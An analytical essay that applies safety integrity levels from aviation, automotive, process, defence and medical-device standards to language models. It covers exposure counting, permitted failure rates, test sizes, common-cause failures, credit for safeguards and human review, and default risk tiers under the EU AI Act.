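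Stelling and colleagues give a good reason to examine catastrophic risks first. Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no second chance. Hospitals and engineers can learn from individual errors if somebody records them. The other risks still need a grade, because a usage policy restricts what customers may do but does not set how thoroughly anyone must test the model's answers.

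The Code of Practice could cover some ordinary errors, since developers must consider risks to public health and safety beyond the four on its fixed list. But a wrong dose probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because even an old, weak model can recommend one.

An analyst who sets a separate level for each category of harm can still use capability thresholds to set the level for deliberate misuse. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating justifies strict development and checking of the safeguards against cyber misuse. It doesn't justify any particular level for medical advice, which requires evidence about how often the model gives wrong answers, how many people act on them and who might catch the mistake.

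## Counting exposure across all deployments

The number of people a model harms depends on how often people use it and how often it fails. Its aggregate exposure, a number that the car industry's ratings don't include, is the total number of occasions, across all deployments, on which a failure could cause a given harm.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whose risk the level should limit. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person suffers harm in a given period. Societal risk covers everyone together, including how many people a single event can harm. For the care-home robot, the tolerable risk was one serious injury per robot in 10,000 years. At that rate, a manufacturer that sells 10,000 robots should expect about one serious injury a year. Selling the robot to more homes increases the societal risk but doesn't change the individual risk to residents of any one home.

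| Measure | What it counts | Effect of ten times as many deployments, each as safe as before |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | One person's chance of harm in a year | None |
| Aviation's numerical target | Failures per flight hour | None |
| Aviation's written definition | Failures over the life of every aircraft of a type | Ten times as many on average |
| ISO 26262 | The share of time a vehicle spends in a situation, and the harm to each person at risk there | None |
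| Societal risk | Harm to everyone, including many people at once | Ten times as many harms on average |

IEC 61508 leaves the choice open, so an analyst could state the tolerable risk per person, per plant or for a whole country.

### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours started as a figure for all flying. An appendix to advisory circular 25.1309-1B, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces it to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s:

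1. The regulator put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours.
2. It estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical. The regulator therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

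The result is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

European guidance in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* calls the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption. The FAA says its probability values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them and the rest of its guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

Accident statistics measure exposure in flights and departures as well as hours, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, which favours hours because the time people spend exposed to a risk relates best to their lives. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours. At one fatal accident per million hours, someone who spent a century in the air would on average be in slightly less than one such accident. A language model has no obvious equivalent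 of the flight hour, since one use might be a single question and another a day's work by an agent.

The FAA requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". It defines this term both as a rate per flight hour and in words, as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. Unlike the rate, the definition in words depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life, and a failure condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 500 would fly 30 million hours, and the condition would occur 0.03 times on average. In a fleet of 10,000, the average would be 0.6, which means a 45% chance of at least one occurrence.

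The FAA tells manufacturers not to apply the well-known number without the definition. Aviation is therefore a precedent for counting every copy of a product, even though the number alone doesn't include the copies.

### Fleet size in ISO 26262

The car standard, ISO (2018), forbids analysts from considering how many vehicles have the item when they estimate exposure. A note explains that the estimate assumes every vehicle has it, so a supplier can't argue for a lower rating on the grounds that few cars do. The note mentions only lower ratings, but the requirement also rules out a higher rating for an item that is in every car.

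An analyst could also lower an exposure rating by dividing one situation into many narrow ones, such as rain at night on a bend, until each seemed rare. The ISO standard requires a level of detail that doesn't inappropriately lower the ASIL, and suggests grouping similar situations. A model developer who split "urgent symptoms" into fifty separate complaints would need to regroup them for the same reason.

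The severity rating focuses on the harm to each person at risk, although several injuries in one accident can raise it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to quantify the whole system's net risk. This is probably less of a problem for carmakers than for AI developers. A driver who buys a car usually sells another or leaves it at home, so much of a popular model's mileage replaces other driving. A language model can add to total exposure by attracting uses that didn't exist before.

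### From tolerated harms to a permitted failure rate

An analyst who wants to include popularity can multiply four quantities:

expected harms a year = uses a year × share of uses in the hazardous situation × chance of a dangerous output × chance that harm follows

The chance of a dangerous output is the factor that development and testing can most directly reduce. Rearranging the formula gives the highest rate that a tolerated number of harms would allow. The assumptions below are invented:

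- People use the model one billion times a day, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ times a year.
- One use in 1,000 happens in a situation where a dangerous output could lead to serious harm.
- One dangerous output in 1,000 does lead to serious harm.
- Society tolerates ten such harms a year from this model.

The permitted rate of dangerous outputs in the hazardous situation is then

10 ÷ (3.65 × 10¹¹ × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

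or about 2.7 in 100,000. A model with a thousandth of the traffic, one million uses a day, could produce dangerous outputs at a rate of about 2.7 in 100 and cause the same ten harms.

The busy model's rate falls in the SIL 4 band and the quieter model's in the SIL 1 band, using IEC 61508's bands for functions needed less than once a year. The three-level difference is due only to popularity. These bands fit if each user counts as a separate case, since 800 million people sharing the billion daily uses would each be in the hazardous situation about once every two years.

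Treating the whole service as one function in continuous use would give a very different answer. A limit of ten harms a year would allow 10,000 dangerous outputs a year, or more than one an hour, which is far too frequent for even SIL 1. The bands can therefore show how much stricter one requirement is than another, but they were not designed for a service with millions of simultaneous users.

The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If one dangerous output in 100 led to harm, instead of one in 1,000, the permitted rate would fall by a factor of ten, which is a whole SIL. Tolerated harms also add up when a developer sets a separate level for each category of harm. Allowing ten harms a year in each of 100 categories means accepting 1,000 harms a year. The British regulator avoided this by fixing the total first and then dividing it.

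### Published figures on rare conversations

Published figures exist for some of these quantities. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
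| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.15% of about 800 million weekly users at 1.2 million people and 0.07% at 560,000. For messages, 0.05% is one in 2,000, so the invented figure of one hazardous use in 1,000 is not unreasonably high, since it has to cover every kind of hazard.

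OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that they may change materially. Rare events are hard to count because even a good detector can raise more false alarms than it finds real cases. If 500 of a million messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A developer who counted the flags would get three times the true number.

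The rate of dangerous outputs is harder to find. OpenAI estimates that, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, its updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't publish the rate for either model. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and these possibilities are two SILs apart.

OpenAI does give absolute results for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's guidelines in 91% of them, and the earlier model in 77%. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it states that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore be meaningless. A response that falls short of the guidelines also isn't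 necessarily dangerous.

OpenAI gives no figure for how often harm follows. Some people in a crisis will come to harm whatever a chatbot tells them, so this factor should count only harm that the output contributed to. The factor also depends on whether anyone else notices the crisis. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such a failure in October. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny OpenAI group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

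### 110,000 trials without a failure

Suppose a developer nevertheless settles on a permitted rate of 2.7 in 100,000 and wants to show that the model meets it. By the calculation the hospital used for its dose questions, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* takes about 3 ÷ *p* independent, representative trials without a dangerous output:

3 ÷ (2.7 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 110,000

A single failure would raise the required number of trials to about 173,000. The model with a thousandth of the traffic would need only 108 trials without a failure.

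This test is large but possible for software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers of critical control systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take three billion trials to demonstrate. They consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks and also want a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they think is currently infeasible for machine learning.

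Somebody must also judge the 110,000 answers. Clinicians would need 5,500 hours at three minutes per answer, and they would sometimes disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when rating responses about mental health. An automated judge would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 safe answers, it would raise about 110 false alarms. Only about three answers would be dangerous at the permitted rate. Clinicians could review the flagged answers, but they would not see any dangerous answer that the automated judge had passed.

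Every trial also has to come from the hazardous situation, because the permitted rate applies only there. If one use in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of ordinary traffic would need 110 million uses to include 110,000 hazardous ones. A model with a billion uses a day reaches 110 million in under three hours. But before release there is no traffic to sample, so the developer has to guess what people will ask.

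The missing operational context is a problem here too, because Braband and Schäbe accept data as representative only if all copies of a system are similar and work in similar environments. A homework helper and a hospital tool don't meet that condition. The developer could sample from both, but it would have to know how much of the hazardous traffic each contributes, and that share changes whenever an integrator launches a new product. Writing more questions doesn't solve this. If testers produce 110,000 trials by rewording 1,000 questions, the trials are not independent, and the formula greatly overstates the evidence.

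Even a random sample can miss a small group. Suppose the model always fails for speakers of one language, who account for one in 100,000 hazardous uses. A sample of 110,000 hazardous uses would include about one of theirs on average, and would have a one in three chance of including none. If the model never fails for anyone else, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, well within the limit.

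Under the earlier assumptions, this flaw causes about 3.7 serious harms a year, all among some 8,000 people. Each of them faces a risk of roughly one in 2,200 a year, while the other users face none. A limit on the total or on the average user's risk doesn't protect these people. The developer would have to test such groups separately, as with the hospital's pregnant patients.

### One flaw in 1,000 hospitals

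The formula gives the average number of harms but doesn't show whether they happen together. Common-cause failures, in which one flaw or event causes failures in several places, can make the number of harms at one time much higher than the average. McDermid and colleagues give a flood and a loss of cooling as examples. They also describe common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. A flaw in a widely used model can cause both kinds of failure.

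Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model to look up doses, and each has a 1% chance of a serious dosing failure in any year. The failures may be independent, but if they come from a shared fault, such as an update that makes the model misread the units for a new drug, then in any given year either every hospital has a failure or none does.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
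| Average number of hospitals failing a year | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result in a year | Between 4 and 17 failures | No failures |
| Chance of a year with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

The number 1,000 understates how bad the worst year is. A hospital that has to stop using its system can borrow staff or send patients elsewhere, but not if every other hospital has the same problem. An integrity level based only on the average would treat the two cases as equal.

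A shared fault also makes a good record less informative. If faults were independent, one year without failures would be strong evidence that the hospitals are safer than people had assumed, but with a shared fault, there is a 90% chance of ten clean years in a row even if the risk is as high as assumed. A developer therefore can't count 1,000 hospitals without incidents as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.

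On the other hand, a single repair can fix a shared fault everywhere, and the first hospital to notice the fault can warn the rest. The developer can also send an update to ten of the 1,000 hospitals first. If a flaw appears during the trial period, the other 990 never receive the faulty update.

Real deployments fall between the two extremes, since hospitals using the same model still have different procedures, staff and backup systems. Suppose a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from local ones. Then an average of nine hospitals fail each year for local reasons, and all the hospitals fail together about once in 1,000 years, so the long-run average is still ten failures a year.

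The FAA doesn't allow any single failure in an aircraft to cause a catastrophe, and it advises manufacturers to check whether parts that seem independent share an error in specification, design, installation or maintenance. These checks address shared causes within a single aircraft, but every aircraft of a type runs the same program. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes linked to MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, among recent system failures, which often arise from unexpected interactions between parts. Every aircraft of the type had the program, but the fatal sequence began only after a faulty sensor reading, and the two crashes happened months apart. A flaw in a language model could likewise go unnoticed in most hospitals until someone asks a question that triggers it.

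### Should a popular model get a stricter level?

Suppose two models fail equally often and their users face identical risks, but one has a thousand times as many users. One argument for giving them the same integrity level is that a patient who asks about chest pain deserves the same protection from either model, just as ISO 26262 treats the occupants of common and rare cars alike. Another is that the benefits also grow with the number of users, since the more popular model correctly sends more people to hospital.

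Giving every model the same allowance of ten harms a year also permits more total harm when the same traffic is spread over more models. If the busy model's billion daily uses were split evenly among 1,000 models, each could cause ten harms a year and stay within its limit, for a total of 10,000. A regulator could instead set one allowance for all models together and divide it in proportion to traffic. Every model would then have the same permitted failure rate. Popularity affected that rate in the earlier example only because models with different amounts of traffic had the same allowance.

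One reason to assign a stricter level to a widely used model is that finding and fixing a flaw takes about the same work however many people use the model, but the benefit grows with the number of users. If two models both produce dangerous outputs at a rate of 2.7 in 100,000, halving that rate prevents five serious harms a year at a billion uses a day, but only one in 200 years at a million uses a day. It is therefore reasonable to require more work on the more widely used model. Common-cause failure strengthens this argument, because a flaw in that model can affect far more people before anyone repairs it.

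The argument from cost seems stronger, as long as a small model doesn't get a lenient level in return. One way to ensure this is to set two limits and apply the stricter one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average user should face at most a one in a million chance of serious harm a year, and that the model should cause at most ten cases of serious harm a year in total.

| | One billion uses a day | One million uses a day |
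|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Highest rate of dangerous outputs under the limit per user | 2.2 in 1,000 | 2.2 in 1,000 |
| Highest rate under the limit of ten harms in total | 2.7 in 100,000 | 2.7 in 100 |
| Stricter of the two, with its SIL band | 2.7 in 100,000 (SIL 4) | 2.2 in 1,000 (SIL 2) |

The two limits are equal at ten million users. Below that number, the per-user limit sets the requirement, and popularity has no effect. Above it, each tenfold increase in traffic makes the requirement ten times stricter, which raises it by one SIL.

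This reduces the problem of dividing traffic among small models but does not remove it. A thousand models with 800,000 users each could still cause 800 harms a year together, compared with ten for the single large model. Products built on the same weights should at least count as one model, whatever their brand names, because they share the same flaws. The developer would also have to set the initial level from the traffic it expects and review that level as it measures actual traffic.

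## How much credit to give safeguards and human review

The permitted failure rates above are based on the assumption that one dangerous output in 1,000 leads to serious harm. Some of the other 999 do no harm by luck, and others because a barrier stops them, for example when a pharmacist spots the wrong dose, a filter blocks the answer or a pump rejects the setting. If these barriers are weaker than the developer assumed, the permitted rate is too high. Safety standards therefore restrict which barriers an analyst may count.

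### Independent, capable and present

An analyst gives credit by lowering the level required of one part because something else can prevent the harm. For example, the pressure tank needed only a SIL 2 shutdown function instead of SIL 3 because it also had an independent device. Carmakers use the controllability rating to give credit when a person can avoid the harm, such as the pedestrian in Kugler Maag's example who jumps clear of the car.

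Process plants use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies probabilities:

accidents a year = triggering events a year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails, and so on

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a process safety consultancy, requires each layer to be independent of the triggering event and of the other layers, and to be big, fast and strong enough to stop the accident.

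A very reliable barrier may still not be capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program in an infusion pump is meant to block any dose outside the pharmacy's limits, and fails to do so once in 100 times. If 80% of dangerous doses are outside the limits, the share that gets through is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

The program therefore reduces the danger by a factor of about five, not 100. Making the program more reliable would hardly help, because it would still allow dangerous doses that fall within the limits.

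A plant engineer analyses one accident scenario at a time and knows which layers of protection the plant has. An integrity level for a general-purpose model covers many uses, so the developer must add a third condition for crediting a barrier, which is that it is present in all of them. A pharmacist's check in one hospital can lower the level for that hospital's product, but not for the release as a whole unless the developer makes the check an assumption of use.

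People can count as layers too. Process Improvement Institute (2026) values human responses to alarms because people can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. The Petro Solutions, an industry website, says such a response must work 90% of the time, and the operator needs enough time to detect, diagnose and respond. HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, would refuse credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor or had other demands on their time. A nurse who sees only the model's answer is in much the same position as an operator with a faulty sensor, and has to open the written procedure to check a dose independently.

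### Rating software by how much it controls

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, includes credit for safeguards and human review in the level. Engineers rate how much control the software has, rather than estimating a software function's probability of failure, and combine this rating with the severity of the possible harm.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
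|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no safe way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
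| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers on the right are software criticality indices, and 1 is the strictest. Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. A single death is enough for a hazard to count as catastrophic.

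The Department wrote the standard for defence equipment, so applying it to language models takes some interpretation. Consider three hospital products, in a hospital where a wrong dose could kill a patient:

- A drafting assistant turns a doctor's notes into a letter for the patient's file. The prescription reaches the pharmacy separately, so nobody has to correct the letter to prevent an overdose. This is category 4, which gives index 3. If the next doctor takes the dose from the letter, however, the assistant has become an adviser.
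- An adviser tells a nurse what dose to give. It fits category 3, with index 2, only if there are several independent safeguards, such as a pharmacist who works out the dose separately and a pump that rejects unusual settings. If the nurse's own judgement is the only safeguard, category 2 is the closest fit, and the index is 1.
- An autonomous agent sets the pump itself. It is in category 1 if nothing can intervene in time and category 2 if an independent mechanism can. Both give index 1, so this difference earns no credit when a patient could die.

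The same release could run in all three products. MIL-STD-882E assigns an index to each software function, so each integrator can use the category that fits. A developer who wants one rating for the release has to use the strictest category among the covered uses, which is category 1 if the release can operate hazardous equipment unsupervised.

Index 1 is also hard to satisfy, because a language model's weights contain no code to analyse. Under the standard, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as high if the required work is incomplete. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk. Nobody can currently analyse the weights fully, so a manager who wanted to use the agent would probably have to seek acceptance of a high risk.

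### Why medical software gets credit only for outside barriers

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, puts software in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause only non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. The Johner Institute explains that a risk control can lower the class only if it is outside the software system. These controls are mostly hardware, such as a motor that physically cannot turn too fast.

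A second, independent software system on its own hardware can also lower the class. A user who checks the values before anyone acts on them can lower it too, although the manufacturer usually has to show through usability tests that the check works. A component that monitors another component within the same software system may make the product safer, but it does not lower the class.

A similar rule would stop developers of language models from counting a safeguard twice. Developers normally leave a release's refusals and filters running when they measure how often it gives dangerous answers, so the result already includes their effect. If developers then counted the filters as a further barrier, they would lower the required integrity level twice for the same protection.

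### Five common safeguards

The table applies the three conditions to safeguards that developers and integrators already use. The verdicts are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

| Safeguard | Independent of the model's error? | Capable of stopping the harm? | Present in every use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No: it is part of the same weights | Against some deliberate misuse, but not honest mistakes | At first, but further training can change it |
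| Input and output filters | Partly: less so if the filter is a similar model | Better for forbidden topics than for wrong facts | Only where the developer or integrator runs them |
| Account checks | Yes: they depend on who the customer is | They limit who can misuse the model but do not correct its answers | Only where someone controls access |
| Usage monitoring | Largely, if it uses other evidence than the model's own judgement | Often too late for the first victim, but may protect later ones | Only where someone can see the traffic |
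| Human review | Only if the reviewer has another source of information | Depends on the task, the time and the reviewer | Only where the integrator requires it |

Refusal training belongs in the evidence about the model itself. Account checks are a better candidate for separate credit, but only against deliberate misuse, so they don't justify relaxing a hospital's requirements for correct doses.

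*Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024) proposes several layers of safeguards, following the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The holes are more likely to line up when one language model guards another, because the two may share the same limitations.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 times, and a second model acting as a guard misses one in ten dangerous answers on a general test. If the two fail independently, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and gets past the guard. But if the guard shares many of the first model's misunderstandings and misses half of its dangerous answers, the figure is one in 200. The guard then reduces the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of two instead of ten. A developer should therefore measure how often the guard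 catches the errors that this particular model makes.

A different model can catch errors that the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could make such a combination laborious to use.

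### How often people catch a model's errors

Many products rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five doctors caught the error. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the tool.

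In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a review worked.

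The table converts these and two other results into the factor by which review reduces errors, which is 1 ÷ (1 − share caught).

| What people reviewed | Share of errors caught | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 33% | 1.5 |
| Programs with hidden defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | 1.7 |
| AI ratings of teaching videos, with planted errors (*EduPanel* (2026)) | 44% | 1.8 |
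| Medical notes made by speech recognition (*For the record*) | 88% | 8 |

The figures for speech recognition come from a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check a record of their own consultation presumably know what it should contain, which makes errors easier to see. *For the record* notes that omissions may still be particularly hard to spot, so a human reviewer and a second model could both overlook the same missing warning.

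None of the four results reaches the 90% expected of a human protection layer. Each SIL step corresponds to a factor of ten, so review that halves the number of errors should not lower the level. The experiments were artificial, and the first three may underestimate what a specialist can do with enough time. Programming skill made a difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

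On the other hand, the experiments contained far more errors than a good model would make, and people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves. Suppose a developer reduces a model's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but the reviewers, who now seldom see an error, catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. The rate of uncaught errors falls from 0.4% to 0.07%, which is less than a sixfold improvement, although the model's own error rate improved tenfold.

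Better displays do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how an agent presents its work. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Reviewers also have to act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort.

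*From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, time, authority and opportunity to intervene. An integrator can test this by planting errors in realistic work and counting how many the usual staff correct. If staff correct all of 29 independent, representative errors, the formula used for the hospital's dose questions gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. Simply telling staff to check every answer is a much weaker safeguard. MIL-STD-882E advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

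### Putting safety in a separate system

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, propose avoiding much of this difficulty by giving the safety function to a conventional system, so the AI does not need a high integrity level. For example, a car could use AI for adaptive cruise control while radar or laser sensors and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the safety system may brake too often, but that is a reliability problem.

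In the first of two designs, the plant already has an independent safety function. An AI takes over ordinary control, and a monitor hands control back to the old controller if the AI performs badly. Engineers have to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI could keep learning while in use.

In the second case, the plant has no independent safety function, so the monitor and the old controller have to keep it safe. Engineers must show that the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that controller fail. Whether they can show this depends largely on how fast the process changes.

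Both designs suit machines with measurable limits and a safe state. A railway signal can turn red and a reactor can shut down, whatever the AI outputs. Winther and Fredriksen consider only physical systems and leave out interaction between people and AI.

Open-ended advice often has no safe state. If a program blocks a chatbot's answer about chest pain, the person may take the silence as a reason to wait. The program cannot measure the person's heart. To judge whether the answer was right, it would need much of the medical knowledge that the developer wanted from the model. A simple program could show an emergency number whenever a message mentions chest pain, but it would deserve credit only for that hazard, and only for descriptions it recognises.

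Narrowing what the product does can create a safe state. If a hospital's tool only quotes doses from written procedures, a conventional program can check each quoted dose against the procedure for the drug and patient group the nurse selected. If the two differ, the program can withhold the answer and open the procedure instead.

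## Which level applies when information is missing

A hospital that narrows its tool in this way knows enough to analyse it, but the developer of the model inside the tool usually doesn't, and sells the model before anyone has done the analysis. The model therefore gets a default tier, which applies until someone supplies evidence for a different level.

Standards bodies, lawmakers and developers have each tried a version of this. The newest version is in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which would help companies apply the EU AI Act. The Act's categories are legal statuses, not integrity levels, but they also determine how much work a supplier must do.

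| Default | Trigger | Level | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, for medical software | Nobody has assigned a class | Class C, the strictest | A documented analysis of the harm a failure could cause |
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Systemic risk | Arguments about the model that the Commission accepts |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 decision | The company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | ASL-3 safeguards | Tests that do rule it out |
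| Draft guidelines, for general-purpose systems | Broad presentation without consistent limits | High-risk | Clear limits in all of the supplier's materials |

### Medical software without a class

Under IEC 62304, the class C requirements apply until the manufacturer assigns a class. If engineers divide the software into parts, each part inherits the class of the whole unless they document a reason for a different one. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail and work out what happens next, so they can't justify a lower class by arguing that failure is rare.

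A device maker can usually leave this default early in development, because it knows what the device does and can classify the software accordingly. The developer of a general-purpose model has no device to analyse and could remain in class C for as long as the model is on sale. A proposed second edition would reduce the three classes to two by removing the middle one.

### Models above a computing threshold

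The AI Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). GPT-6 Astra is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it adds an interface and other software that let people use a model.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

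6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just below the threshold. With 120 billion weights the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models would probably be about equally dangerous, but a developer can do this sum before training starts and without knowing a single customer.

A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users.

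Like the companies' capability thresholds, this default does not cover ordinary errors such as a misquoted dose.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold that required them. It said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, so later tests could have reversed it. It ruled out the need for the next level up, and it kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, at ASL-2.

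The default therefore applied to one model and one kind of danger, and it depended on the company's own judgement of what it could rule out. Developers have since handled such doubts inconsistently. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical after such doubts, while Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for novel weapons despite "some uncertainty". Anthropic may have had less doubt about Mythos 5.1 than about Opus 4, but outsiders can't check because the company hasn't said how much doubt triggers the higher level.

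### Systems sold for almost anything

An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. In the first, the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. In the second, the system's intended purpose includes a listed use in one of eight areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Suppliers of high-risk systems have duties on data, documentation, human oversight and monitoring.

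The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act leaves out many dangerous ones. General medical advice is not one of its eight areas, so a hospital's dosing tool would more likely qualify as high-risk by being a medical device. The list does include systems that rank job applicants, even though their mistakes rarely injure anyone.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An assistant advertised for any office task can therefore count as intended for recruitment, even if its provider never thought about that use.

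Suppose three companies sell nearly identical office assistants:

- The first company never mentions recruitment and promises help with "any task at work". Its assistant is high-risk by default.
- The second forbids recruitment in its terms of service, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant to rank applicants. The assistant is still high-risk, because a bare exclusion is insufficient if the provider's examples or positioning promote the use.
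- The third excludes recruitment and every other listed use in its contracts, instructions and advertising, and describes concretely what the assistant is for. This company has the best case for avoiding the high-risk category.

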